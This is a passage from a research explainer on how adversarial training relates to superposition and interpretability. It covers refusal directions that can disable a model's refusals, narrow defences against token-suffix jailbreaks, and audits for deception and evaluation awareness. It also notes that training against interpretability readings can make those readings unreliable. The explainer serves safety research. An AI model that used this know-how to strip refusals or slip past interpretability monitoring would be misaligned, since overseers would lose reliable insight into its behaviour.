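They explain informally why adversarial training should reduce overlap. Let $I(x,y;\theta)$ be the interference between features when a network with weights $\theta$ processes an example. Ordinary training keeps the average interference on the training data $\mathcal{D}$ low:

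$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\,[I(x,y;\theta)]$$

Adversarial training instead keeps it low on the worst of many unusual datasets $\mathcal{D}'$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\mathcal{D}'} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}'}\,[I(x,y;\theta)]$$

Suppose one network has an interference of 0.01 on 99% of ordinary inputs and 5 on the other 1%, while a second has 0.1 on every input. The averages are 0.06 and 0.1, so ordinary training favors the first network. An attacker can push the first network's inputs towards the 1%, so adversarial training favors the second.

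The example also shows that the two aims can conflict. A researcher studying typical inputs would find the first network cleaner, with a tenth of the interference, and the second easier to understand only on rare inputs. Rare inputs matter in safety audits because a model that almost always behaves well may still do something dangerous in an unusual situation. But someone who mainly wants to know how a model writes code or translates German could be better off with the standard network.

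#### Studying the robust model instead

Leonard Bereska, who later led the work on effective features, proposed in 2024 that researchers reverse-engineer robust models because such models may be simpler. The GPT-2 experiment gives this idea some support, since the robust model needed fewer edges to reproduce almost all of a behaviour.

Researchers can study the robust model directly if the developer deploys it. If the developer deploys the standard model instead, a robust copy is useful only to the extent that the two share mechanisms. Some evidence suggests that they do. Gorton and Lewis compared pairs of toy networks trained at the same sparsity and found that the robust network in each pair had less superposition, but its features were arranged very similarly to those of the standard network. In addition, the refusal direction from a version of Llama-2-7B-chat that had undergone latent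 adversarial training was more effective at disabling the original model's refusals than the original's own refusal direction.

However, a robust copy may lack some of the standard model's features, as Elimadi's toy networks did. This is a serious problem for an audit, because the behaviour an auditor worries about may depend on a rarely used feature.

Bereska and colleagues later found that networks with spare capacity can gain effective features from adversarial training. A robust model therefore isn't necessarily the simpler one, which also makes Bereska's proposal less certain.

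### What would less superposition cost?

If superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, the goals of robustness and interpretability look aligned. But superposition also lets a network behave like a much larger one in which each feature has its own unit. Gorton and Lewis conclude that, under this hypothesis, a network can't become robust without giving up some of this advantage.

The toy calculations suggest roughly how many features a model could lose, or how much larger it could have to be, to become more robust. When $k$ features per dimension are spread evenly, an attacker can move one feature's reading by $\sqrt{k}$ times the budget. Halving this effect requires cutting $k$ to a quarter of its value. A layer with five features per dimension would have to go down to 1.25, either by dropping 75% of its features or by becoming four times as wide. If every unit connects to every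 unit in the next layer, making all layers four times as wide takes 16 times as many weights.

A real model might need much less. Many features may contribute little to its performance, and a wide network with few active features doesn't need every connection. The calculation also assumes that overlap is the only source of vulnerability. But it illustrates why a developer might prefer adding classifiers to removing superposition.

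If this argument is right, robustness and interpretability both compete with capability rather than with each other, and a developer who gives up some capability for one gets some of the other. The capability losses measured in language models have so far been modest. For example, latent adversarial training lowered Llama-3-8B's general knowledge score only slightly. But that training targeted harmful requests, and nobody measured whether it reduced superposition, so the small loss isn't evidence for or against the capacity argument.

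Larger models may lose less capability when they are trained to be robust, and the smaller accuracy gap in recent robust image classifiers is consistent with this. But if a model becomes robust by using spare capacity, it has less need to drop features or reduce their overlap. Larger models could then also gain less interpretability from the training.

### The cost of computing the attacks

A ten-step attack adds ten forward and backward passes to every training update. The attack steps don't need gradients for the weights, so the update takes somewhat less than 11 times as much computation as an ordinary one. Few developers would accept that increase throughout a frontier model's training.

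Adversarial training takes far less compute when it is applied to only a small part of a model's training. If refusal training accounted for 1% of the model's computation, using ten-step attacks in that part would raise the total by at most 10%. Compute requirements therefore favour narrow adversarial training, aimed at a few behaviours such as refusing harmful requests.

This matters for interpretability because the best evidence from a language model comes from broad adversarial training. Elimadi attacked GPT-2 on ordinary web text, and the attacks affected everything the model was learning to predict. Training a model against attacks only in cases where it should refuse creates pressure to change how it represents harmful requests, but little pressure to change how it represents grammar, geography or computer code. This narrower training is more practical, but it is less likely to simplify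 the whole network.

Attacks that take less computation could change this. Attacks on embeddings take far less than searches for strings of tokens, and they can work on any text. ReFAT takes even less, but it applies only to refusal.

A developer who wants interpretability for its own sake also has simpler options than adversarial training. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced superposition too, and it requires almost no extra computation. They suggest that dropout works by limiting the network's capacity, so it may well reduce capability somewhat. A fair test would compare how well people can explain networks trained with each method at the same loss of capability.

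### Defences against particular attacks

Training on a few known attacks can also make a model more robust without making anything in it simpler. Suppose a developer trains a chat model on jailbreaks that end in a string of random-looking tokens. The model could learn to recognise the harmful request regardless of what follows it, or it could learn to detect strange strings and refuse whenever one appears. Both strategies would work equally well against this attack. But the second adds a component, leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and would not stop a jailbreak written in ordinary prose.

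Robustness is often this narrow. Networks trained against single-step attacks have failed against PGD, and even a billion-parameter image classifier trained against $L_\infty$ attacks did much worse against $L_1$ attacks. A high score against the training attack is therefore poor evidence of a simpler network. These results don't prove that the networks contain special-case defences, since a general mechanism could also have limits.

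Testing with adaptive attackers helps expose special-case defences, because the attackers can look for ways around them. Interpretability could help too. If researchers find a component that is active only on strings of random-looking tokens, they can switch it off and see which attacks start working again. If only one family of attacks does, the defence is probably a special case and the developer knows that more training is needed. Interpretability would then improve robustness directly, whether or not both come from reduced superposition.

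### Training on attacks and training on readings

Adversarial training differs from training a model against the readings of an interpretability tool, though the two are easy to confuse. In adversarial training, the developer changes the model's input and scores its answer. When training against a tool, the developer scores the model's internals, for example by penalising the model whenever the tool detects a deception feature. Latent adversarial training is closer to ordinary adversarial training because it scores only what the model writes, even though its attacks change the activations.

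Training against the readings of an interpretability tool can make those readings less reliable.

Ordinary adversarial training doesn't raise this problem in the same way, because it uses no interpretability tool. ReFAT is a borderline case. It scores only the model's answers, but it builds its attacks from an interpretability result, the refusal direction. After training, that direction no longer explains the model's refusals. This is the clearest example so far of a conflict between robustness and interpretability.

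Developers can also act on a reading without including it in the training objective. Anthropic's researchers used readings to trace Opus 4.6's unexpected changes of language to particular training data. Correcting such data removes a cause of the behaviour, and researchers can then use the same tool to check whether the correction worked. The distinction between training on readings and acting on them in other ways will also matter for Goodfire's work, because OpenAI plans to use the findings to improve its models. Developers could make their audits easier to judge by stating which tools, if any, they used in training.

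### How far does the evidence reach?

The models behind the main results are small by the standards of 2026.

| What researchers measured | Largest adversarially trained model |
| --- | --- |
| Exact overlap between features | Toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions |
| How well people predict single units | ResNet-50, about 25 million parameters |
| SAE error and active features | GPT-2 Small, 124 million parameters |
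| Circuit size | GPT-2 Small, 124 million parameters |
| Refusal directions | Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, about 8 billion parameters |

Evidence about a single behaviour covers models of up to about 8 billion parameters, but evidence about features and circuits in general comes from models no larger than GPT-2 Small. Extrapolating from GPT-2 Small to frontier models isn't safe, because the effect on the number of features could go either way. Frontier models are much larger, which might leave them with spare capacity, but they also learn far more, which might use it up.

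Bereska and colleagues note that researchers had used SAEs to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet by 2024, with similar results for GPT-4, so SAEs themselves are not the obstacle. The 2026 audits go further and follow particular concepts through training, but they measure how often a model shows a state such as evaluation awareness, not how much its features overlap or how large its circuits are.

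Comparing published figures for successive models wouldn't show whether robustness and interpretability compete either. Mythos 5.2 shows more evaluation awareness than Opus 5.5, but the two differ in many ways besides robustness. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in robustness but share their weights, so their internals are identical.

A developer could make a much better comparison by running the last stage of training twice from the same checkpoint, once with attacks and once without, and comparing SAE features in the two models. Researchers should also repeat the audit to see whether the tools detect evaluation awareness or deception more accurately in the robust model. The audit results would address developers' concerns more directly than a count of features.

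The two training runs would cost little compared with a frontier model's full training, but they require access to the checkpoints and training data. OpenAI is giving its embedded assessors this kind of access where their work requires it. Goodfire would be an obvious choice to make the comparison, since Gorton and Lewis have already made a similar one between robust and standard image classifiers.
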